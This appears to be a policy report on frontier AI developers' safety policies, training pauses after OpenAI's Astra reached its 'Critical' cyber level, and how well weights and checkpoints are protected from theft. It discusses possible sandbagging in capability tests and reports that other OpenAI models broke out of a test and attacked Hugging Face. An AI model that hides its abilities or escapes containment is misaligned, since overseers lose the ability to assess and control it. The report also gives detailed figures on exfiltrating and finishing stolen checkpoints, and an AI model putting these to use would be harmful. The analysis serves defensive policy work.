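Even if Astra held back in its hacking tests, it still reached OpenAI's highest risk category. Hidden ability would matter more in biology, where Astra scored below the highest threshold on all four of the tests that OpenAI now uses. On an older protein test, Astra and a version of it without the usual refusals both scored zero, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. The test had flaws, and OpenAI has retired it, so this is not good evidence of sandbagging. But a company that saw only the score would have trouble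 telling a weak model from one that was holding back.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets the company's risk thresholds, has two remedies for sandbagging. Testers can find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or assume the model's ability is at the upper end of what the evidence allows. The second is easier to apply, but it would make the company pause more often.

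### The Astra pause

The highest risk category in the same framework is Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

Astra was already doing useful work before OpenAI decided that it might be Critical. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 2 August that Astra had solved 10 long-standing mathematics problems. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. The detection lag was therefore probably at least four days, assuming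 that the version that solved the problems already had the hacking ability. It was probably much longer, because Astra must have solved the problems before the announcement, and OpenAI has not said when in training the hacking ability appeared.

OpenAI described what it did next in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026).

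| Date in 2026 | Finding or decision | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical | Internal Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Astra work that met the rules, under wider monitoring |
| 18 August | Progress report | A "significant number" of Astra tasks, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Some Astra training and tests, with safety work first in line to resume |
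| 28 August | New requirements in place for large runs | Some smaller experimental runs | The large reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | Release | Public access to the most advanced hacking abilities | Wider use, with safeguards |

The restrictions of 7 August were a response to test results and a written threshold. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, in response to an accident in July, when other OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* combines the two episodes in its summary and so presents the attack as the reason for the 7 August restrictions on Astra. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the attack.

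To its credit, OpenAI ordered the stronger protection 25 days before the firm conclusion of 1 September. But it did not stop all work on Astra. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security standards for that level. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not specified them when it published the policy. OpenAI introduced new security requirements after it had the model, and paused only the work that fell short of them.

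This may satisfy the wording, since the halt ends once the standards exist. But the commitment is weaker than it appears, because the company could control how long the halt lasted by choosing how quickly to write the standards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, the company announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

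### What OpenAI did to protect the weights

On 7 August, OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. The system card lists encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, limits on outgoing network traffic, and systems to detect and block attempts to copy weights out. OpenAI does not name the strongest attacker these measures should stop in the card, or say when each was in place. In December, the former White House official Brianna Rosen judged that the company's security still fell short of RAND's SL3.

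Encryption helps protect a model's weights if a thief copies the stored file without getting the key. It helps less while the model is running, because the machines normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. OpenAI kept some Astra work going throughout August, so it could not just keep the weights encrypted in storage. A complete halt would have allowed that, but it would also have stopped the tests and safety work.

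Many of the other measures were mainly meant to keep Astra from attacking anyone, but some also make theft harder. For example, it is hard to launch an attack or send out a huge file from a machine with no route to the internet.

Astra's test results also cast some doubt on the defences around it. OpenAI built a test from 22 pieces of software like those in its own systems, and Astra broke into 10 of them, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that further layers of protection surround this software, but anyone with a model as capable as Astra would have a better chance of getting through the first layer. A test that finds greater hacking ability therefore shows that theft of the weights would be more dangerous, and suggests that they may also be easier to steal.

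Better monitoring may help the company notice a problem sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened. According to OpenAI, its new system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity by a model, and it uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is a large improvement for catching a model that misbehaves, but the system may never detect a human thief with a stolen password.

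Fortune reports that OpenAI has deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part in the attack. Unless OpenAI also deleted the model's weights, it still has to guard them.

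## Where developers' safety policies place the trigger

OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra followed a written policy. Other large AI developers have similar documents, often called frontier safety policies. These describe the abilities a company regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. For preventing theft, it matters whether the policy requires stronger security before the company trains a dangerous model or only before it releases one.

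### Five policies compared

Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 versions described below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed. ASL-3, in the first row, is Anthropic's name for a set of protections that includes security against criminals and other non-state thieves.

| Company and version | What triggers action | When | What must stop | When stronger protection of the weights is due |
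|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026), since amended | A judgement about risk, based on tests and regular risk reports | Mostly after training | Nothing automatically, and Anthropic may carry on if a competitor has a comparable model | ASL-3 security applies already; security against states is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Evidence that a model is High or Critical | High: after training. Critical: during development | High: release. Critical: further development, until OpenAI has set its standards | High: when the model reaches that level. Critical: during development |
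| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A test suggests that a model is near a "critical capability level" | During or after training | General release, and for AI research skills also large-scale internal use, until the company approves a written safety case | No fixed date; the company recommends RAND levels from SL2 to SL4 |
| Meta, February 2025 | An assessment that a model could enable a catastrophe | During development or before release | High: release. Critical: development | When the model reaches High, as far as is practicable |
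| xAI, August 2025 | Poor results on tests of refusals and honesty | Before release | Release | No later date; xAI claims security against motivated non-state thieves |

Under all five policies, the company acts on evidence about a model it has at least partly trained. A worrying result may lead it to postpone the next model, but no company promises to cancel a training run because of a forecast.

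The policies differ most in what has to stop. OpenAI and Meta each describe a level of danger at which the company halts development. Google DeepMind holds back release and, for models that could speed up AI research, large-scale internal use. At xAI, only release depends on evaluation results. A company that has promised only to hold back release can keep its promise while storing the weights of a model it considers too dangerous to release.

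Meta's policy limits access to a dangerous model to a small group of people and calls for protection against theft, but only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A company that finds good security too expensive could use that phrase to justify leaving its weights on ordinary servers.

The companies also disagree about which thieves to guard against. For a model that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, Google DeepMind recommends roughly SL2, which should stop professional hackers making a moderate effort. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a higher standard for much the same ability, requiring protection against non-state thieves in general. Both companies wanted the strongest security for models that could automate AI research. This makes sense because a major state can already build weapons of mass destruction without help from AI, while a model that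 automates research could give it something it lacks.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards against misuse by customers before release, so OpenAI may finish training the model, store it and study it while still building them. The policy separately requires security controls for the weights of a High model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

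A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

However, "during development" is later than "before training". OpenAI usually has to test at least a checkpoint before it can place a model in either category, and by then it has weights to protect. OpenAI had Astra's weights before it had written the security standards for a Critical model.

OpenAI's policy also lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

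OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026, but no new version appears to be public as of early December.

### Anthropic's first promise

Anthropic's policy has changed more than the others, and its first version came closest to a pause before training. That version (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It separated the risks of using a model from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. Its first example of a containment risk was a stolen model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction.

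Anthropic tied containment measures to training because the danger came from possessing the model. It promised to have the ASL-3 measures ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to pause training if a model's abilities were about to outgrow the measures in place. Security had to be strong enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model and states would find it expensive to do so.

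Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic included anything the model could do after further work costing up to 1% of its training cost. For GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, that would be $780,000. Including this work was sensible because thieves could do it too, but a state could easily spend more.

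Anthropic planned to test for warning signs after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, so that it could stop in time. It also planned tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the warning tests so that a model would fail them at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

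The safety margin between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability has to be larger than the gap between tests. Suppose the warning signs appear at 10 units of effective compute and the dangerous ability at 60, a sixfold margin. Anthropic tests the model at 9 units and finds nothing. It tests again at 36 units, a fourfold gap, and finds the warning signs, so it can stop well before 60. If the margin were only threefold, the dangerous ability would appear at 30 units, before the second test.

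But nobody knew whether a sixfold margin was enough. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear how much larger a model would have to be to pose a significant risk, and that tests for such risks were "fundamentally difficult". If an ability appeared suddenly, or testers missed the early signs, the run could produce a dangerous model before anyone stopped it. Still, this version combined the two kinds of trigger well, by using tests of a partly trained, still harmless model to stop the run before it produced a dangerous one.

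### The 2025 versions

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold step but used it to decide which models needed full testing. A model qualified if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, as judged by automated tests in risky subjects, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure their effect. Other models needed no further tests unless Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for them.

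When a model did get the full tests, Anthropic would act as though it had crossed a dangerous threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. Version 2.2, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025, kept this rule and the following thresholds.

| What the model can do | Security required |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3, against non-state thieves |
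| Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4, not yet specified |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4, against thieves working for states |

Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve, but it promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. This is a better rule than OpenAI's, which lets the company write the standards after it discovers that a model is Critical. But Anthropic's rule depends on knowing before training that a model will cross the threshold.

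Version 2.2 also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. It no longer required protection against insiders working for a state or employees with broad access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. The company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the biological weapons threshold, but its policy required the protections because it could not rule this out.

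### What a security gap means for theft

The 2025 policy appears strict about possession, since it allowed Anthropic to "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place and Anthropic had checked that the model did not need stronger ones. But it made an exception if Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, in which case Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could.

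Suppose tests in June suggest that a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company has only ASL-2 security, which should stop most opportunistic attackers, and needs until September to reach ASL-3. In the meantime, it can lock some staff out, disconnect some machines and watch the rest more closely. If a criminal group gets past these measures in July and copies the weights, the company may still reach ASL-3 in September and comply with its policy, even though the group will still have the model.

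Temporary measures work much better against misuse by customers than against theft. The company can close the account of a customer who abuses the model, but it cannot take access away from someone who has a copy of the weights. For theft, security in the worst week may therefore matter more than the level the company eventually reaches. The exception also let the company that wanted to keep the model decide what counted as "prompt" and "acceptable".

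The length of the gap depends on which attacker the company has to stop. A company that has already started working toward ASL-3 might reach it in a few months, but if a threshold calls for protection against states, the gap could last years. The detection lag adds to the gap in either case.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two stronger measures for when the company lacked the required security for a model. Anthropic would pause the training of any other model that became equally capable, and it would delete the first model's weights if temporary protection was not good enough. It expected to need such drastic steps only rarely.

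The 2023 version avoided the problem in principle by requiring the security to be ready before training. A model might still have been trained before its security was ready if a test had missed a dangerous ability, but that would have been a failure of the policy, whereas the 2025 version allowed for it.

### Version 3.0 and the weaker promise to pause

Anthropic replaced the policy again on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

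Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer pauses and others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the responsible developer can no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

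Anthropic rejected this kind of reasoning in 2023. In a footnote to the first version of its safety policy, it wrote that its safety levels should ignore the effects of other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The fact that other models posed a catastrophic risk, it added, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

How well the new argument applies to theft depends on how the competitor released its model. If it published the weights, criminals and states can already download them, so stealing Anthropic's model would gain them little. If it offers the model only through an API, it can still refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. In that case, a second company that trains an equally dangerous model gives thieves another set of weights to target, and they need to steal only one.

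Holden Karnofsky supported the change, although his 2024 primer on if-then commitments said that a company should not even store a dangerous model it could not protect. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking its promises, but argues that people had made important decisions based on them. He also expects the change to make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments.

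Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models and their safeguards every three to six months, and maintains a list of safety goals that it can change. According to thezvi, the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can each veto big advances in capability. He concludes that this is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

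Some security requirements became stricter. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections across its models, and its security must now also guard against insiders. It recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and meet RAND's SL4, which should stop standard operations by leading state institutions. Anthropic has not promised to do this if other developers don't. thezvi finds that odd, since Anthropic presents the recommendations as what is needed to keep the industry's models safe.

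### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic has since revised the policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that help develop novel biological and chemical weapons. It also describes changes to which dates the reports cover, what Anthropic can redact from them and who reviews them. The report discusses unreleased models and the review before staff start using a new one, so Anthropic starts assessing risk before release.

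The policy may also have been triggered in November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its stock market listing. This is weak evidence, because an AI wrote the Swedish article from the headline and opening lines of the Financial Times report. The article also does not establish which part Anthropic activated or whether any work stopped.

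Anthropic decided to postpone its next pretraining run until its safeguards were stronger. This would have fitted the 2023 policy well, but the decision came nine months after the company weakened its promise to pause. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents the delay and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A company can evidently pause before training without a strict policy, but outsiders can't count on it to do so again.

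### What the law requires before release

Current laws apply to some models before release, mostly by requiring companies to report and plan. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework covering how they secure the weights of unreleased models and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law does not let the state stop a training run.

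The EU's AI Act also has duties that can begin early. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers must also provide adequate cybersecurity for models that pose a systemic risk. But the Act mainly governs models on the European market. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that the American and European rules of 2025 focus on systems that outside customers use. Unclear definitions of what the rules cover could let internal systems escape oversight.

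The American government has also halted the use of a company's models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two Anthropic models ended on 12 June 2026 because of export controls and resumed on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic still had the models during the interruption and had to guard them.

Anthropic has proposed new federal law several times. In June 2026, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By October the company was circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico story, gives its main terms:

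- The government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
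- The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
- No other federal body or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

This trigger would come late, because the weights would almost certainly exist by the time an evaluator could find an imminent danger of that size. A judge's order to stop using the model would not delete the weights. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. According to The News International, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

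### Amodei's proposal for training

On 30 November, about six weeks after reports of the draft bill, Amodei went further and proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators based inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a link between progress in capability and in safety. According to Diario TI, the law would apply only to frontier companies.

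Companies would have to assess their risks before training, internal use and release. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary but one that summarises the plan in some detail, says companies would share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. This matters for security because a public assessment could help a thief identify which model to steal and where its defences were weak.

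Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would do the testing. According to HotAir, this would include trying to breach the security protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets. If the testers found an unacceptable risk, regulators could block release, internal use or training.

Amodei's last principle would also let regulators block training when a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. He prefers this to caps on compute. A qualified government agency would set the capability thresholds, and Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for them. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.

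The agency would need a forecast of the model's abilities to apply these thresholds before a run, but it could judge the company's security without one. The computing clusters, access rules and monitoring that will protect the model can be in place before training, so testers could attack them then, perhaps using dummy files instead of weights. The agency could refuse to let training start until the defences reached, say, SL3 or SL4. It would still need a rough idea of the model's abilities to choose the required level, but a mistake in the forecast would matter less if that level were high.

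Amodei's November essay is hard to reconcile with the October draft. The draft would have allowed only a judge to suspend a model, while the essay would give regulators a say over training. The draft would also have overridden certain state laws, but Amodei now wants a federal law to be "primarily" a minimum that states can exceed. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that companies would remain liable for harm they cause even if they followed the new rules. Perhaps the draft reflects what Anthropic thinks Congress might pass, while the essay reflects what Amodei thinks Congress should pass.

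HotAir mainly objects that people with ties to Anthropic would end up auditing the whole industry. The site is partisan and quick to impute motives, but the independence of the testers is a real problem. The October draft would have let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings, and an evaluator that hopes for repeat business may still be lenient with a client.

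In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the risk assessments but doubts that a law could describe them well enough to stop a company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its own policy. Security tests seem harder to game than written assessments because testers either reach the protected files or they don't, though a company could still limit what testers may try.

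Other critics want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Their ban would be an indefinite pause before training. To enforce it before such a model existed, the government would have to decide which training runs could produce one.

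## Runs halted partway and the checkpoints they leave

A frontier training run lasts weeks or months, so a developer can also stop one partway through. The developer then has a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. What a thief could do with it depends on how far the training had progressed and whether the thief can continue it.

### Why developers save so many copies

Large training runs are interrupted often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's record of 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days of training Llama 3. That is one every 2.8 hours on about 16,000 GPUs. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 27 minutes. Without a saved checkpoint, the developer would have to restart training from the beginning after each failure.

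Developers need older checkpoints as well as the latest one because the loss sometimes jumps during training. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) describes these jumps as hard to predict. The most workable remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the jump, change something and try again.

According to *BitSnap* (2025), developers typically save a checkpoint every few hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Saving more often slows the training, and much recent research aims to reduce this slowdown. Han and colleagues keep copies in the memory of the machine doing the work, in a neighbouring machine's memory, and in remote storage. They save small records of the latest changes to memory often, and full copies to remote storage less often. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes a system that backs up every step to the memory of neighbouring machines and writes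 to lasting storage only when something fails.

These are research systems. Han and colleagues tested theirs on 16 GPUs, and frontier developers publish little about what they use. But in any large run the current weights sit on many machines at once, and a thief needs only one complete set. Halting the run helps a little, because the copies in memory disappear when staff switch the machines off or give them other work, but the copies in remote storage remain.

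### A worked storage example

In the common setup that Han and colleagues describe, a model's weights take up 2 bytes per parameter. The optimizer, the algorithm that decides how to change each weight, keeps another 12. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore have 2 terabytes of weights, and a full checkpoint, which includes the optimizer state, would take up 14 terabytes. Maurya and colleagues measured similar proportions in a model with 7 billion parameters, which had 13 gigabytes of weights and 82 gigabytes of optimizer state.

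The run takes 28 days and 500,000 steps. If the company saves a full checkpoint every 500 steps, or about every 40 minutes, it will have saved 1,000 by the end. Keeping them all would take 14,000 terabytes, so the company deletes most of them. It keeps the three latest in full, and only the weights from every 25,000th step. The remaining files still take up 82 terabytes and hold 23 copies of the model.

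A thief who could send out 100 megabits a second unnoticed would need just under two days to steal one set of weights and 13 days to steal a full checkpoint. *BitSnap* reports compressing saved weights to a sixteenth of their size, which would cut the time for the weights to less than three hours if it worked on this model.

Systems that save only the latest changes create another risk. A thief who has already stolen one full copy could update it by taking the much smaller files of changes, which might not trigger an alarm set to catch transfers of several terabytes.

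### What the optimizer state adds

Most developers train with an optimizer called Adam or a close relative. For every weight, Adam keeps two running averages. At each step it calculates the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly, and then updates the averages and the weight. Leaving out some small corrections, and with common settings, the rule is:

m = 0.9 × (old m) + 0.1 × g

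v = 0.999 × (old v) + 0.001 × g²

new weight = old weight − s × m / √v

Here s sets the step size. The average m smooths out noise in the gradient, and v makes the steps smaller for weights with large gradients. If someone restarts the run without m and v, the first steps can be badly sized and may undo some of the training.

A thief who has only the weights can resume training without the optimizer state. Maurya and colleagues call that state essential for restarting a run, and it is for a developer who wants to resume exactly where the run stopped, but a thief doesn't need to be that exact. With these settings, m mostly reflects the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000, so the thief can start both averages at zero, take very small steps for a while, and have usable averages again after a thousand steps or so. That is 0.2% of a 500,000-step run. People do much the same whenever they fine-tune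 a published model that came without its optimizer state.

The optimizer state is therefore convenient for a thief but not decisive, and a company gains little by guarding it more closely than the weights. The company should not guard it less closely either, because anyone who steals the optimizer files also gets the model. Of the 12 bytes per parameter, 4 are for m, 4 are for v, and 4 hold a more precise copy of the weight itself.

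A full checkpoint also contains small files with the run's settings and random seeds. In the 7-billion-parameter model, these totaled about 40 megabytes. They are easy to overlook and to steal, and a thief would learn part of the training recipe from them.

### What the model can do when the run stops

During training, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found that the loss curves of models of different sizes follow the same shape after a simple rescaling, provided the developer scales the training settings with the model. A developer can therefore use small runs to estimate what a large run's loss will be after a tenth or half of its training.

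The formula from the earlier example, L = 0.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.1), gives a rough estimate of the loss of a checkpoint from an unfinished run. Suppose the company plans to use 10,000 units of compute, which should bring the loss to about 0.70. The loss is about 0.815 after 100 units, 0.75 after 1,000, and 0.713 after 5,000. The second half of the run uses as much compute as the first but lowers the loss by only about 0.014.

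A model stopped at the halfway point is somewhat worse than this suggests, because the formula describes finished runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss further. But a thief with the halfway checkpoint could start lowering the rate immediately and skip much of the remaining training.

A checkpoint from the first few percent of a run is worth little. Its abilities are poor, and a thief who could finish the run could have done that first part without stealing anything. A checkpoint from near the end of pretraining is almost a complete base model. It may still lack some skills, since a skill can appear with a very small drop in the loss, but nobody can be sure which ones without testing it.

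If the company stops between pretraining and reinforcement learning, it has a finished base model that is good at continuing text but much worse at long tasks. People disagree about how much this weakness matters. If Pachocki is right that pretraining creates a model's abilities, someone who steals the base model already has most of what is dangerous. But the nearly equal losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggest that later training adds a great deal to what a model can do in practice. If both are true, a base model would be very valuable to a thief who can train it further, but much less so to one who just wants to use it.

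Once reinforcement learning is under way, a thief could usually steal any of several versions of the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, both a pre-release checkpoint of Astra and a "helpful-only" one, which lacks the usual refusals in biology. The helpful-only version was the first model to give an answer that earned full marks on SecureBio's test of evading DNA order screening, though the reviewers were unsure whether the answer would work in practice. Testers need such versions to find out what a model can do, but one of them would also be more useful to a thief seeking a biological weapon than the product OpenAI sells.

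### Running a stolen checkpoint and finishing it

To run the trillion-parameter model, a thief has to hold 2 terabytes of weights in GPU memory, which takes 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, plus some room for the calculations. Continuing to train it requires holding the full 14 terabytes, which takes 175 GPUs before any allowance for gradients and other working data, and training on only that many would be far too slow.

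In the report's earlier example of a large run, 100,000 chips worked for about four weeks, or 2.8 million chip-days. The time a thief would need to finish such a run depends mostly on when it stopped:

| Share of the run already done | Chip-days left | Time with 2,000 chips | Time with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,520,000 | 3.5 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 1,400,000 | 23 months | 20 weeks |
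| 90% | 280,000 | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |

The largest runs may need more than this. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in its biggest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The thief also needs text to train on. The model will learn from data other than the developer's, but the result may be worse. Many developers save their best data for the last part of pretraining, so a thief who takes a late checkpoint may lack the data that would have improved it most.

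The code is also a minor obstacle for a thief. A checkpoint is a large set of files, divided according to how the developer split the work among its GPUs. When Maurya and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, its checkpoint consisted of 172 files of weights, 16 of optimizer state and 16 of other information. A thief would have to put these back together and, to continue the run, divide them again to suit a different set of machines. A competent engineer could do this, but it would take time. Developers face the same problem whenever their own hardware changes, and Han and colleagues built a tool for it into their system.

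Skill is a bigger obstacle. Somebody has to keep thousands of chips working through daily failures, notice when the loss jumps, and decide which checkpoint to go back to and what to change. Much of this knowledge is in the heads of the developer's staff.

A criminal group could rent 25 GPUs but would have great trouble assembling 10,000 and the people to run them. Against such thieves, halting a run before the model becomes dangerous works nearly as well as never starting it. But a major state or rival AI company with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to do the whole run itself, and only four weeks to finish a stolen one that had stopped at 90%. Current security is also least likely to keep out states and rival companies.

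### Stopping just short of a loss limit

A company that has promised not to train a model below a certain loss can monitor the loss during the run and halt as it nears that limit. The company keeps its promise, but the checkpoint left behind needs very little further training to cross the limit.

In the same formula, a limit of 0.72 corresponds to about 3,677 units of compute. The table shows where the run would stand at four possible stopping points.

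| Loss when the company stops | Units already spent | Units still needed to reach 0.72 | Share of the compute left for the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 1,024 | 2,653 | 72% |
| 0.730 | 2,357 | 1,320 | 36% |
| 0.725 | 2,937 | 740 | 20% |
| 0.721 | 3,514 | 163 | 4% |

The loss curve is so flat at this stage that small differences in loss correspond to large amounts of compute. A company that stops at a loss of 0.721 has already done 96% of the training a thief would need, even though stopping there looks cautious to the company. Stopping with a margin of 0.03 leaves nearly three quarters of that training undone.

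*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong about enforcing a pause, recommends pausing far enough below a dangerous level of ability that others would catch a rogue actor before it reached that level. The higher the level at which developers pause, the less time a rogue actor needs to reach a dangerous one. The post cites the nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent.

Suppose reaching 0.72 takes 2.8 million chip-days in total and the thief has 10,000 chips. If a company stops at 0.721, the thief needs about 12 more days to get there. If it stops at 0.725, the thief needs eight weeks, and if it stops at 0.750, more than six months.

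That time is useful only if someone knows about the theft. Inspectors can visit a known enrichment plant, but a company that hasn't noticed the theft of a checkpoint will not alert anyone. The margin also has to cover improvements in training methods, which would let the thief reach the limit with less compute than the developer's formula predicts. It protects only against further pretraining, not against a thief who goes straight to reinforcement learning.

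### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

Right after the Hugging Face attack that summer, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI announced this two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, and has not given a start date. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

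In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) calls the pause the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made the work more urgent.

The hold on the largest run falls between a pause before training and a pause after it. OpenAI already had the base model and versions of Astra that were solving research problems in mathematics. The held run was meant to produce stronger versions. It had probably not begun, since OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August. But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" a "previously paused" run, which could mean that part of the training was already done. If so, a checkpoint from that run was also in storage.

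The hold modestly reduced the risk from theft. It delayed a stronger Astra by some weeks, and by the time that model existed, OpenAI had put new security requirements in place for large runs. During those weeks a thief could still have taken the base model or the existing versions of Astra, one of which already seemed dangerous. A criminal group would have been limited to using those models as they were, but a state with enough chips and expertise could have begun its own reinforcement learning on the base model while OpenAI waited.

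Pausing reinforcement learning also removes the model's weights from some exposed machines. The model attempts many tasks during this training, often with tools, so developers load it onto many machines that run untrusted code. OpenAI counted its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work because they could combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. It used the pause to isolate this work better, remove shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduce accounts' permanent access. OpenAI was mainly concerned about what the models might do, but the same changes would also hinder an intruder.

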